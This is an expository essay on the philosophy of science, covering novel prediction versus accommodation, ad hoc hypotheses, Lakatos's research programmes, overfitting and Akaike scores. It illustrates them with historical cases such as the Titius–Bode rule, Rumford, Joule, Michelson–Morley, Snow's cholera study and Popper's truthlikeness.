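Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, compare dark matter to Neptune, and a new law of gravity to Einstein's explanation of Mercury. It is not yet settled which comparison is right. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) judges that modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) predicts some observations better than the standard theory with dark matter. But MOND still leaves some mass missing in galaxy clusters, and *Dark Matter* (2024) concludes that no convincing change to gravity has yet reproduced all the anomalies. According to *Why did the dark matter hypothesis supersede modified gravity in the 1980s?* (2025), the vast majority of scientists still regard modified gravity as unworkable, despite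 attempts to make MOND compatible with relativity.

The evidence for dark matter is much broader than the evidence for Vulcan was, because it comes from clusters of galaxies and the early universe as well as from single galaxies. But nobody has detected a particle of it. *Annotated bibliography* (2023) describes the astronomer Stacy McGaugh's worry that, without a detection, dark matter begins to resemble the ether. Physicists have ruled out many candidate particles, but others remain possible, just as Seeliger could still propose dust after decades of failed searches for a planet.

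## Novel predictions, ad hoc adjustments and declining research programmes

Astronomers kept Newton's theory and tried to explain both the errors in Uranus's orbit and the advance of Mercury's perihelion by proposing an unseen planet for each. The first proposal led them to Neptune, but they never found the second planet. Philosophers have long tried to determine when such an addition counts in a theory's favour. They also disagree about whether a theory deserves more trust for predicting a fact than for *accommodating* it, which means fitting a fact the theorist already knew.

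### What makes a prediction novel

Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must therefore be true. His contemporary John Stuart Mill thought such successes would impress only "the ignorant vulgar". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the economist John Maynard Keynes agreed that a hypothesis gains nothing from being proposed before the evidence is known. He thought such hypotheses seem stronger only because their authors usually had some other reason to propose them.

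A prediction has *temporal novelty* if nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory. By this definition, Einstein's prediction of the advance of Mercury's perihelion was not novel, because astronomers had known about the advance since 1859. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a looser definition, now called *use novelty*, which allows the theorist to know the fact but not to use it to build the theory. Mercury's advance qualifies, since Einstein had nothing in his theory to adjust to fit it.

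Zahar's own wording was slightly different, requiring that the fact play no part in the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Einstein had tested an earlier version of his theory against Mercury in 1913, so Mercury's advance arguably fails that condition. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, also lists Musgrave's definition, on which a fact is novel for a theory if no rival theory explains it. Mercury's advance meets that definition too.

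Many philosophers object that use novelty makes the evidence for a theory depend on what its inventor was thinking. John Worrall answers by asking whether the theorist *needed* the fact, whatever he did with it. His example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Suppose this light passes through two slits half a millimetre apart and forms bright bands 1.18 millimetres apart on a screen a metre away. The wavelength is then 1.18 × 0.5/1,000 millimetres, or 0.00059 millimetres.

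The spacing of these bands is not evidence that light is a wave, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. But with the wavelength known, the theory implies that a single slit a tenth of a millimetre wide will produce its first dark band 5.9 millimetres from the centre. That prediction could have failed, so its success supports both the wave theory and the calculated wavelength. Worrall (2014) insists in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it makes no difference whether the theory or the evidence came first.

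### Popper on ad hoc rescues

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that evidence supports a theory only if it confirms a risky prediction, one we would not otherwise have expected to come true. He called an added assumption *ad hoc* if someone introduces it to remove a particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently. Le Verrier's planet inside Mercury's orbit was not ad hoc in this sense, because astronomers could look for it crossing the Sun. Seeliger's adjustable dust was closer to ad hoc.

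An adjustment made after a failed prediction can be reasonable. In 1919 two expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would shift their apparent positions by up to 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of photographs supported the prediction and a third did not. The astronomers discarded the third set because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends their decision, arguing that they had evidence about the mirror, but another philosopher, Robert Hudson, questions how good that evidence was.

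An ad hoc assumption can also turn out to be true. Energy seemed to disappear when certain atomic nuclei decayed, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle was carrying it away. He doubted that anyone would ever detect the particle, but physicists detected it in 1956, and it is now called the neutrino.

### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's rules would make scientists give up good theories too early. Newton's theory, for instance, could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it. Lakatos believed that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted". In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), he therefore evaluates a whole series of theories, which he calls a *research programme*.

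The theories in a programme share a *hard core* that its supporters refuse to give up. For Newtonians, this was the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. We cannot predict a planet's position from these laws without assumptions about the masses and positions of the bodies involved. Lakatos calls such assumptions the *protective belt*. A failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is false, and supporters change the belt. A programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a set of hints about what to change, such as "look for another body whose gravity could be responsible".

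A programme is *progressive* if each change to the belt predicts some new fact and at least some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes predict nothing new or their new predictions fail. Lakatos gives the example of Halley's comet, whose return Edmond Halley predicted from Newton's theory. Lakatos exaggerates greatly when he writes that Halley calculated the return "to the minute". Halley expected the comet around the end of 1758, and an observer first saw it on Christmas Day that year.

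Zahar and Lakatos also extended Popper's notion of an ad hoc change. They counted a change as ad hoc if it met any of these conditions:

- It has no new testable consequences.
- It has new consequences, but nobody has confirmed any of them.
- It has confirmed consequences, but does not fit the programme's usual way of solving problems.

The search for Vulcan shows how the judgement that a hypothesis is ad hoc can change with time. Proposing such a planet in 1859 followed the Newtonian heuristic, and Vulcan came to look ad hoc only because nobody could confirm its predicted transits. Hall's new exponent for the force of gravity altered the hard core, so by Lakatos's definition it belonged to a different programme.

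By this standard, Newtonian work on Mercury was degenerating by 1900. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. He also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, but chemists found that chlorine's was about 35.5. A century later, physicists discovered that about three quarters of natural chlorine atoms weigh 35 and the rest 37.

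Lakatos therefore thought that supporters of a degenerating programme could honestly stay with it as long as they kept a public record of its failures. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit rules nothing out, since a scientist who may wait ten years for a recovery may as well wait twenty. Lakatos could answer that he was offering a way to judge how a programme had done so far, not a rule about when to quit. But then an astronomer in 1900 could not have used his standard to decide whether to give up on unseen matter near the Sun.

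Lakatos did not claim that progress proves truth either. He accepted that clever and lucky supporters could keep a programme progressive for many years even if its theories were false. He thought that connecting progress with truth requires a further principle, which his method does not supply.

### Overfitting

A theory can gain support from facts it was built to fit, though some philosophers have denied this. Colin Howson gave a simple counterexample. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 600 are black. The hypothesis that about 60 percent of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

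In Howson's example, we already know what kind of process produced the data and lack only one number. The risk is greater when we can also choose the form of the hypothesis. Suppose a spring stretches by exactly 2 centimetres for each kilogram hung from it. Someone measures the stretch for 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms, with a typical error of half a centimetre, and gets 2.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 7.5 centimetres.

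No straight line passes through all four points, but a cubic curve, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³, can, because it has four adjustable numbers. The cubic predicts that 5 kilograms will stretch the spring by only 2.5 centimetres, less than 2 kilograms did. The best straight line predicts 9.5 centimetres, and the true answer is 10. The cubic has *overfitted* the data, meaning it has fitted the measurement errors as well as the spring's behaviour. The errors in this set make the cubic's prediction unusually inaccurate. Over many sets of measurements with errors of this size, its prediction for 5 kilograms would typically be wrong by about 4 centimetres, and the straight line's by about 0.6.

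The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to allow for this in 1973. For each type of curve, we find the version that fits best, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, and subtract the number of adjustable numbers, *k*:

score = ln Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − *k*

The type with the highest score should predict new data of the same kind most accurately. We subtract *k* because each adjustable number fits errors in the old data, which on average raises the logarithm by a half for the old data and lowers it by a half for new data.

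If the errors follow a bell curve, the logarithm is minus the sum of the squared misses divided by twice the square of the typical error, which is 0.5 here. We can ignore the added constant because it is the same for every curve.

| Type of curve | *k* | Sum of squared misses | Score | Prediction for 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 17 | −34 − 1 = −35 | 5.0 cm |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.8 | −1.6 − 2 = −3.6 | 9.5 cm |
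| Quadratic | 3 | 0.8 | −1.6 − 3 = −4.6 | 9.5 cm |
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4.0 | 2.5 cm |

The straight line scores higher, but only narrowly, because four measurements are not much evidence. The Bayesian information criterion instead subtracts half of *k* times the logarithm of the number of measurements. With four measurements this penalty is lighter than Akaike's, and the cubic would score slightly higher. With eight or more, it is heavier.

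### Counting the numbers in Ptolemy and Copernicus

Philosophers had usually thought that judging simplicity takes great insight. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, writes that it was "quite a revelation" when Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew philosophers' attention to Akaike's work in 1994. Forster and Sober applied that work to the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus, arguing that Copernicus's system has fewer adjustable numbers because a single motion of the Earth replaces a separate motion in Ptolemy's model of each planet.

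We can check this with the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Ptolemy's model for each planet has seven adjustable numbers, or 21 in all. Two of the seven are the rate and starting position of the planet's motion round its epicycle. In a Sun-centred version, these two numbers describe the Earth's motion, so all three planets share them and the total falls to 17. If the two versions fit the observations equally well, the Sun-centred one scores 4 points higher. To match that score, the Ptolemaic version would have to make the observations about 55 times as probable as the Sun-centred one does.

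This count is right only if Ptolemy could choose those numbers separately for each planet. But he had a rule that tied every outer planet's epicycle to the Sun, and with that rule his total is also 17. So the argument depends on whether we count the rule as part of his theory or as something he added after looking at the sky. Tycho's system also has 17 numbers, so we cannot use Akaike's criterion to decide whether the Earth moves.

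### Penny and Annie

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use the same idea to explain why successful predictions often impress us more than theories fitted to known data. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and then correctly predicts the rest. Annie builds hers after seeing all the data. If both propose the same theory, or if we can calculate their theories' Akaike scores, it doesn't matter that only Penny made predictions. But if we don't know what their theories are or how they built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

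Patrick Maher had earlier described a more extreme case. One person correctly predicts 99 tosses of a coin, and another writes down the same 99 results after seeing them. Both then predict heads on the next toss. We trust the first person far more because she must have some reliable method, since someone guessing would be right 99 times in a row only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Marc Lange pointed out that this difference in trust almost vanishes if the results alternate between heads and tails, because anyone can then see the pattern.

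On these arguments, prediction is a sign of something else, such as a good method or a natural pattern. If we can examine the method or the pattern directly, we learn little more from the prediction. Accommodation can have an advantage, because it uses more data. If Penny draws a straight line through the first two measurements of the spring, she will expect 5 kilograms to stretch it by 6.5 centimetres, while Annie's line, fitted to all four measurements, gives 9.5 centimetres.

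Besides overfitting, accommodation carries the risk of mistaking chance links for real ones. Mayo discusses a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If a researcher compares 100 unrelated pairs and accepts any link that would arise by chance one time in 20, she should expect to find about five. Each may look convincing to someone who doesn't know about the comparisons that found no link.

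### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius published a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, which Johann Bode made well known from 1772. In units of the Earth–Sun distance, it is

*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. For Mercury, we leave out the second term.

| Body | *n* | Distance by the rule | Actual distance |
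|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | – | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Titius knew of only six planets. To fit them, his rule used three numbers (0.4, 0.3 and 2), made an exception for Mercury, and left a gap between Mars and Jupiter, so the close fit was weak evidence for the rule.

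Then William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, at almost exactly the next distance in the series. Each planet that Titius knew was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before it. If Uranus was equally likely to be anywhere in that range beyond Saturn, it had only about 1 chance in 25 of matching the rule so closely. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in the gap. These successes were novel in every sense, since nobody had known of either body.

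The success with Ceres was partly luck. Ceres is the largest body in a belt of small bodies that orbit at many distances from the Sun. Vesta, which is brighter, orbits at 2.36 astronomical units, so the rule would have looked much less impressive if astronomers had found Vesta first.

Le Verrier and the English mathematician John Couch Adams both started from the distance the rule predicted when they calculated Neptune's position. But Neptune is much closer to the Sun than the rule predicts. Someone could rescue the rule by leaving out Neptune and putting Pluto, whose average distance is 39.5, in its place. This would be an ad hoc adjustment, because the only reason to leave out Neptune is that it doesn't fit.

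Nobody has found a mechanism that would produce the Titius-Bode rule. Planets that orbit too close together disturb one another, so the gaps between surviving planets tend to widen with distance from the Sun. A doubling rule will roughly fit many systems spaced this way. Newton's law explained why each planet moved as it did, but the Titius-Bode rule gave astronomers no reason to expect the pattern to continue or to stop.

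### How the false theories score

Most of the false theories in the earlier cases made at least one novel prediction that came true. In 1849, for example, James Thomson used Carnot's theory, which relied on caloric, to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, and his brother William soon confirmed it by experiment. The table includes Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit for comparison.

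| Theory | Correct prediction | Unknown at the time? | Unused in building the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicycles | Mars is brightest in the middle of its loop | No | Probably |
| Phlogiston | Lead calx turns into lead in hydrogen | Yes | Yes |
| Caloric | Pressure lowers the freezing point of water | Yes | Yes |
| Ether | A disc's shadow has a bright spot at its centre | Yes, apart from a forgotten report | Yes |
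| Miasma | Fewer people die of cholera on higher ground | Yes | Yes, apart from the exact formula |
| Titius–Bode | The distance of Uranus | Yes | Yes |
| General relativity | Mercury's perihelion advances by an extra 43 arcseconds a century | No | Yes |

Humoral medicine has no comparable success, and Vulcan's predicted transits failed. Temporal novelty is a poor guide here, since phlogiston meets the criterion but Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit does not. Einstein's explanation does count as a success under use novelty, but so does every false theory in the table. Historians also disagree about whether scientists at the time valued novel predictions more highly. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) notes that philosophers dispute this even for the bright spot.

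A table of successes also makes these theories look better than they were, because it leaves out their failures. Ptolemy's theory was badly wrong about the Moon's apparent size, and Priestley's version of phlogiston theory was wrong about the weight of the lead he made. An astronomer or chemist who counted such failures would have trusted these theories less, even without knowing what would replace them.

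Realists have proposed stricter tests. In 2014 Alai suggested that a prediction should count in a theory's favour only if the theorist did not need the predicted fact to build the theory, the fact was improbable beforehand, and it was different in kind from the facts the theory was built on. This would probably exclude the distance of Uranus, which is the same kind of fact as the other distances in the Titius–Bode rule. The bright spot, which Poisson had thought absurd, would still count.

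If a prediction is novel, nobody adjusted the theory to fit it, but its success may still be due to luck, as it largely was with Ceres, or to a true part of a false theory, as it was with the bright spot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauvain Leconte proposed in 2017 that a successful prediction justifies believing that some part of the theory is true, but does not show which part. That fits the ether theory, since the bright spot alone did not show physicists that Fresnel was right about waves but wrong about a medium.

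## What exposed the errors

The evidence against the ether and caloric came from experiments other than those on the bright spot and the speed of sound, which could not have exposed either error. Most physicists took years to accept what that evidence meant, and doctors were just as slow to stop blaming cholera on foul air.

### Rumford's cannon

In the 1790s Count Rumford supervised the boring of brass cannon in Munich and noticed how hot the metal became. Supporters of caloric could explain the heat by supposing that metal chips hold less caloric than solid metal, so cutting the metal sets some free. *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798) describes Rumford's test of this idea. He heated equal weights of chips and sawn slices to 210°F and dropped them into equal amounts of cold water. Both warmed the water from 59½°F to 63°F, so boring had not changed the metal's capacity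 for heat.

Rumford pressed a blunt borer against the bottom of a hollow brass cylinder while horses turned the cylinder. The 113-pound cylinder warmed from 60°F to 130°F in half an hour. The borer had scraped off less than 2 ounces of dust, about a 948th of the cylinder's weight. To supply the heat, the dust would have had to give up enough to warm its own weight of brass by 66,360°F (948 × 70). When Rumford surrounded the cylinder with nearly 19 pounds of cold water, the water boiled after two and a half hours.

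If caloric cannot be created, a cylinder that starts with a finite amount and gives out the same amount in each run must eventually have none left. Rumford repeated the half-hour experiment several times and found no sign that the heat was running out. He concluded that anything a body can supply without limit "cannot possibly be a material substance", and that heat was probably motion.

The weak point in Rumford's argument is that he made only a few runs and did not know how much heat the metal held in total. His test with the chips measured only the heat needed to warm the metal by a degree, so a supporter of caloric could reply that the store was enormous. By modern figures, the cylinder would have had to cool by about 385°F to supply the heat of the longest run, and it started only 520°F above absolute zero, so a second run would have exhausted the store. But nobody in 1798 knew where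 absolute zero was, and latent caloric might have made the store larger.

### Joule's paddle wheel

James Joule, a brewer's son who experimented in his cellar, measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1850), he describes two lead weights of about 29 pounds each that turned a paddle wheel in a copper vessel of water as they sank. He let them fall 63 inches, wound them up again and repeated this 20 times before measuring the temperature. His averages for 40 such experiments give this calculation:

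1. After allowing for friction in the pulleys, the weights pulled with a force of 57.6 pounds through a total of 105 feet. With a small addition for the stretch of the string, they did 6,067 foot-pounds of work.
2. The water, vessel and wheel together needed as much heat as 13.92 pounds of water, and they warmed by 0.563°F. That heat would warm 7.84 pounds of water by 1°F.
3. Dividing 6,067 by 7.84 gives about 774 foot-pounds to warm a pound of water by 1°F.

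Correcting for the buoyancy of the air reduced Joule's figure from stirring water to 772.7 foot-pounds of work for the heat that warms a pound of water by 1°F. He got 774.1 by stirring mercury and 775.0 by rubbing cast iron on cast iron. The modern value is 778. Joule also calculated a figure from Rumford's experiment by assuming that one horse had worked at the standard rate for two and a half hours. He got 1,034 and noted that this should be too high because Rumford had ignored the heat that escaped.

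If rubbing only released stored caloric, there would be no reason for water, mercury and iron to release the same amount for the same work. We should expect this agreement if the work becomes heat. But Michael Faraday, who refereed Joule's paper for the Royal Society, objected that a fixed ratio between work and heat does not prove that one turns into the other. *Heat, work and subtle fluids* (Young, 2015) recounts that Joule had to remove his conclusion that friction converts mechanical power into heat. Faraday was right about the logic of that one experiment, but Young argues that he ignored the evidence Joule had published during the 1840s, which included the heating and cooling of air as it was compressed or expanded.

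In 1850 Clausius repaired Carnot's argument, which answered Thomson's worry about losing Carnot's results. In 1852 the Royal Society gave Joule a medal for the paper it had earlier required him to change.

### Michelson and Morley

Fresnel had supposed that the ether outside transparent materials stays still while the Earth moves through it. If so, light on Earth should take slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of the Earth's motion than across it. Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), looked for this difference. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along paths at right angles, and brought them back together to form a pattern of light and dark bands, called *fringes*.

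Let *L* be the length of each path, *v* the Earth's speed and *c* the speed of light. Along the direction of motion, the light gains on the far mirror at speed *c* − *v* and returns at *c* + *v*, so the round trip takes

*L*/(*c* − *v*) + *L*/(*c* + *v*) ≈ (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/*c*²)

Across the motion, the light has to slant forwards to meet the moving mirror. Its speed straight across is √(*c*² − *v*²), and the round trip takes

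2*L*/√(*c*² − *v*²) ≈ (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/(2*c*²))

In the time between these, light travels a distance *Lv*²/*c*². Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees swaps the two paths, so the fringes should shift by twice this distance, measured in wavelengths. The Earth travels at 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so *v*²/*c*² is 10⁻⁸. Repeated reflections made each path about 11 metres long. Yellow light has a wavelength of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, which gives

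2 × 11 × 10⁻⁸/(5.5 × 10⁻⁷) = 0.4

In Michelson's first attempt, in 1881, the expected shift was only 0.04 of a fringe, and vibration disturbed the apparatus even at two in the morning. This time he and Morley mounted the mirrors on a stone slab floating in mercury. They kept the slab turning, once every six minutes, and took a reading at each of 16 marks. The shift they measured was certainly less than 0.02 of a fringe and probably less than 0.01.

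Michelson and Morley thought they had refuted Fresnel's explanation of aberration, though they did not conclude that there was no ether. They thought the ether near the ground might move with the Earth, and suggested repeating the experiment on a mountain top. But an ether that moved with the Earth made aberration hard to explain, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had found a contradiction in the best attempt to explain it.

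### How Lorentz kept the ether

George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion through the ether, by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This would shorten an 11-metre path by about a tenth of a wavelength. Light's round-trip time along the motion becomes 2*L*/(*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)), the same as the time across it, so the fringes should not shift. In Lorentz's theory, motion through the ether alters electric forces, and he explained the contraction by supposing that it alters the forces holding solids together in the same way.

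Popper later cited the contraction as an ad hoc assumption, but the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that physicists could test it. Even with the contraction, the light's travel time depends on the Earth's speed through the ether, so if one path is longer than the other, the fringes should drift as that speed changes during the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike found no such drift in 1932.

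That result ruled out contraction as the only effect, but by then Lorentz's theory also implied that moving clocks run slow by the same factor. A clock travelling with the apparatus would therefore measure light's round trip as 2*L*/*c* at any speed. Henri Poincaré corrected the remaining mistakes in 1905, and the finished theory made the same predictions as special relativity, which Einstein published that year.

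Lorentz's ether therefore resembles Newton's absolute space. In both theories, one state of motion is true rest, but nobody can find out which. Einstein called the ether "superfluous" because he could derive the contraction and the slow clocks from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and so is the speed of light. Lorentz had to assume that every force and every clock changes in just the way that hides the ether. Most physicists reasonably preferred Einstein's version, but no observation contradicted Lorentz's, and he still preferred an ether when he died in 1928.

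### Snow and the two water companies

Supporters of the miasma theory could explain why cholera was worst in filthy districts, because the air there was as foul as the water. John Snow needed people who breathed the same air but drank different water, and he found them in south London. Two water companies had once competed there and laid pipes down the same streets. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake up the Thames, beyond London's sewage. The Southwark and Vauxhall company kept pumping from Battersea.

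In *Cholera and the Water Supply* (1856), Snow describes 300,000 people, rich and poor, in two groups that differed in almost nothing except their water supply. Neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. When cholera returned in 1854, he traced the supply of each house where someone had died. If the residents had no receipt, he could test the water for salt, because Southwark and Vauxhall's tidal water contained about 40 times as much as Lambeth's.

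| Period in 1854 | Deaths per 10,000, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths per 10,000, Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 weeks | 10.7 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Next 3 weeks | 36.7 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Last 10 weeks | 91.7 | 18.0 | 5 |
| Whole epidemic | 160 | 27 | 6 |

The last row is higher than the sum of the others because Snow divided the deaths with no identified supplier among the suppliers. The ratio fell over the course of the epidemic, which we would expect if people also caught cholera from one another.

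The Lambeth customers had not been healthier to begin with. According to Snow's *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), their districts had suffered just as badly in 1849, when both companies supplied water contaminated with sewage. In 1854, a poor and crowded riverside part of Lambeth had 27 deaths per 10,000 residents, while Clapham, which was better-off and sparsely populated, had 103.

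An official inquiry under John Simon found a smaller difference, with 125 deaths per 10,000 in houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company and 37 in those supplied by Lambeth. Its clerks had matched lists of addresses, and Snow objected that many houses had no numbers or had numbers that changed. Because far more people had died in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, most mistakes would count one of that company's deaths as Lambeth's. Even by Simon's figures, the death rate was more than three times as high in Southwark and Vauxhall houses.

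Some people who blamed filth could still argue that ordinary rotting matter might be harmful in water as well as in air. Snow answered with evidence from the well in Broad Street, Soho. A cesspool had leaked into it for months while hundreds of people drank the water, and there were only a few scattered cases of cholera nearby. Then someone who used the privy above the cesspool caught the disease, and within two or three days more than 500 people fell ill.

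### Hamburg and Altona

In 1892 Hamburg and the smaller city of Altona were separated only by a border that ran through continuous streets. Both cities got their drinking water from the river Elbe. Hamburg took its water from upstream of the city and did not filter it. Altona took its water from downstream, after Hamburg's sewage had entered the river, but filtered it slowly through beds of sand.

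Cholera killed about 8,600 people in Hamburg in 1892, more than 1 percent of the population. In neighboring Altona it killed a few hundred, many of whom had probably caught it in Hamburg. The two cities shared the same air, soil and weather, and Altona's water was dirtier than Hamburg's before filtering. One block of houses on the Hamburg side got its water from Altona, and nobody in that block caught cholera.

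By then doctors could also see the cause of cholera, a bacterium that Robert Koch had identified in 1883 and 1884. Max von Pettenkofer, a leading hygienist in Munich, still held that it could not cause an epidemic without the right conditions in the soil. In October 1892 he swallowed a culture of the bacteria, suffered only diarrhoea, and thought he had proved his point, but few doctors still agreed with him.

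### What each exposure needed

The next table shows how many years passed between the first clear evidence against an idea and the time when most specialists had given it up. The dates are rough.

| Idea | What exposed the error | First evidence against it | Developed rival | Mostly given up | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's planetary models | Sharper measurement (Kepler's 8 arcminutes) and a new observable (the phases of Venus) | About 150, from the Moon's size | 1543 | About 1650 | 1,500 |
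| A motionless Earth | A rival theory (Newton's), then sharper measurement (aberration and parallax) | 1720s | 1687 | About 1750 | 25 |
| Phlogiston | Sharper measurement (Lavoisier's weighing) and a rival theory | Before 1700 | 1770s | 1790s | 90 or more |
| Caloric | New conditions (prolonged friction), sharper measurement and a rival theory | 1798 | 1850 | 1850s | 55 |
| The ether | Sharper measurement and a rival theory | 1887 | 1905 | About 1915 | 30 |
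| Miasma as the cause of cholera | Separating two correlated causes, then a new observable (the bacterium) | 1854 | 1849 | 1890s | 40 |
| Bleeding for pneumonia | Separating the treatment's effect from natural recovery | 1835 | None needed | Late 19th century | 50 |
| Vulcan | Sharper measurement (eclipse photographs) | 1860 | None needed | About 1908 | 50 |
| Newton's law close to the Sun | New conditions (strong gravity) and a rival theory | 1859 | 1915 | About 1920 | 60 |

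Snow could separate the effects of bad air and bad water only because competing water companies happened to supply the same streets. More accurate instruments would not have exposed the error in miasma theory, because low ground had both the worst air and the worst water, however precisely Farr measured its height.

### Did any theory fall without a rival?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists abandon an established theory only when they have a replacement. Until then, they treat a failed prediction as a puzzle to solve. The broad theories in the table fit this well. Chemists kept phlogiston for most of a century despite the extra weight of calces, and physicists kept caloric for 52 years despite Rumford's result. Once Clausius offered a replacement, most physicists abandoned caloric within about a decade.

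Historians often date the end of an old theory to the success of the new one, and we should allow for that. Even so, Thomson's worry about Carnot was a real obstacle to abandoning caloric, because physicists used it in their calculations.

Astronomers gave up narrower claims without replacing them, because they could still calculate everything else. The Lick Observatory's photographs of 1908 persuaded most astronomers that there was no planet inside Mercury's orbit, seven years before Einstein explained Mercury's motion. The Titius–Bode rule lost its standing when Neptune was found at a different distance from the Sun than the rule predicted, and no other rule replaced it.

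A rival theory was not always enough to expose an error. Snow published his theory of cholera in 1849 and had strong statistical evidence for it by 1854, but he could not show anyone what in the water caused the disease.

Feyerabend went further than Kuhn, arguing that scientists sometimes need a rival theory to find the evidence against the accepted one. His example was Brownian motion, the endless jiggling of tiny particles in water. The particles move by taking heat from the water alone, which violates a strict reading of the second law of thermodynamics. Nobody could measure such small amounts of heat directly. Physicists recognised the conflict only after Einstein, in 1905, used the theory that heat is molecular motion to calculate how far the particles should drift.

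Several of the errors in the table were found without the help of a rival theory. Le Verrier found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit while applying Newton's law, and Michelson believed in the ether whose effect he was trying to measure. The case of cholera supports Feyerabend's view better. Farr, who believed in miasma, had sorted the deaths of 1849 by height above the river. The registrars of south London began to record which company supplied water to each victim's house only in late August 1854, after Snow had shown Farr his first results.

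## Approximate truth and old theories as limiting cases

Several of the theories that exposed these errors were false too. Kepler's ellipses replaced Ptolemy's circles, but planets don't follow exact ellipses, because they pull on one another. Newton's theory explained those pulls but was wrong about Mercury's orbit. Most people would still say Kepler was closer to the truth than Ptolemy, and Newton closer than Kepler. Realists rely on such judgements when they claim that successful theories are approximately true, but philosophers have found it hard to explain what the judgements mean.

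The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) starts with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "There are nine planets" and "there are nine billion planets" are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. Closeness to the truth also differs from probability. "There are zero or more planets" is certain to be true but gives no information about how many there are.

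### Popper's definition

Karl Popper published the first serious definition of closeness to the truth in 1963. Every false theory has some true consequences. For example, "There are nine planets" is false, and it implies that the number of planets is odd, which is also false, but it also implies that there are more than five, which is true. Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and also has at least one more true consequence or one fewer false one.

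In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this definition. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, set out the proof in two halves. One half shows that a false theory cannot gain a truth without gaining a falsehood:

1. Let B be the claim that there are nine planets. Let A be the same claim with a truth added, that the Earth goes round the Sun.
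2. A implies "there are nine planets and the Earth goes round the Sun". This is false, because half of it is false.
3. B does not imply that sentence, because nothing about the Earth's motion follows from B. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.

The other half shows that a false theory cannot avoid a falsehood without losing a truth:

1. Now let A be the claim that there are nine planets, and let B add a falsehood, that the Sun goes round the Earth.
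2. B implies "if there are nine planets, the Sun goes round the Earth". Logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true.
3. A does not imply that sentence. If it did, A would also imply that the Sun goes round the Earth, since A already implies that there are nine planets. So A lacks a true consequence that B has.

The proof doesn't depend on the planetary example. We can always use "and" to join an extra truth to one of A's falsehoods, and we can always put a falsehood that A avoids after an "if". In *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, Smith (1984) states that one theory can be closer to the truth than another only if it contains no false sentences, a result he also credits to John Harris.

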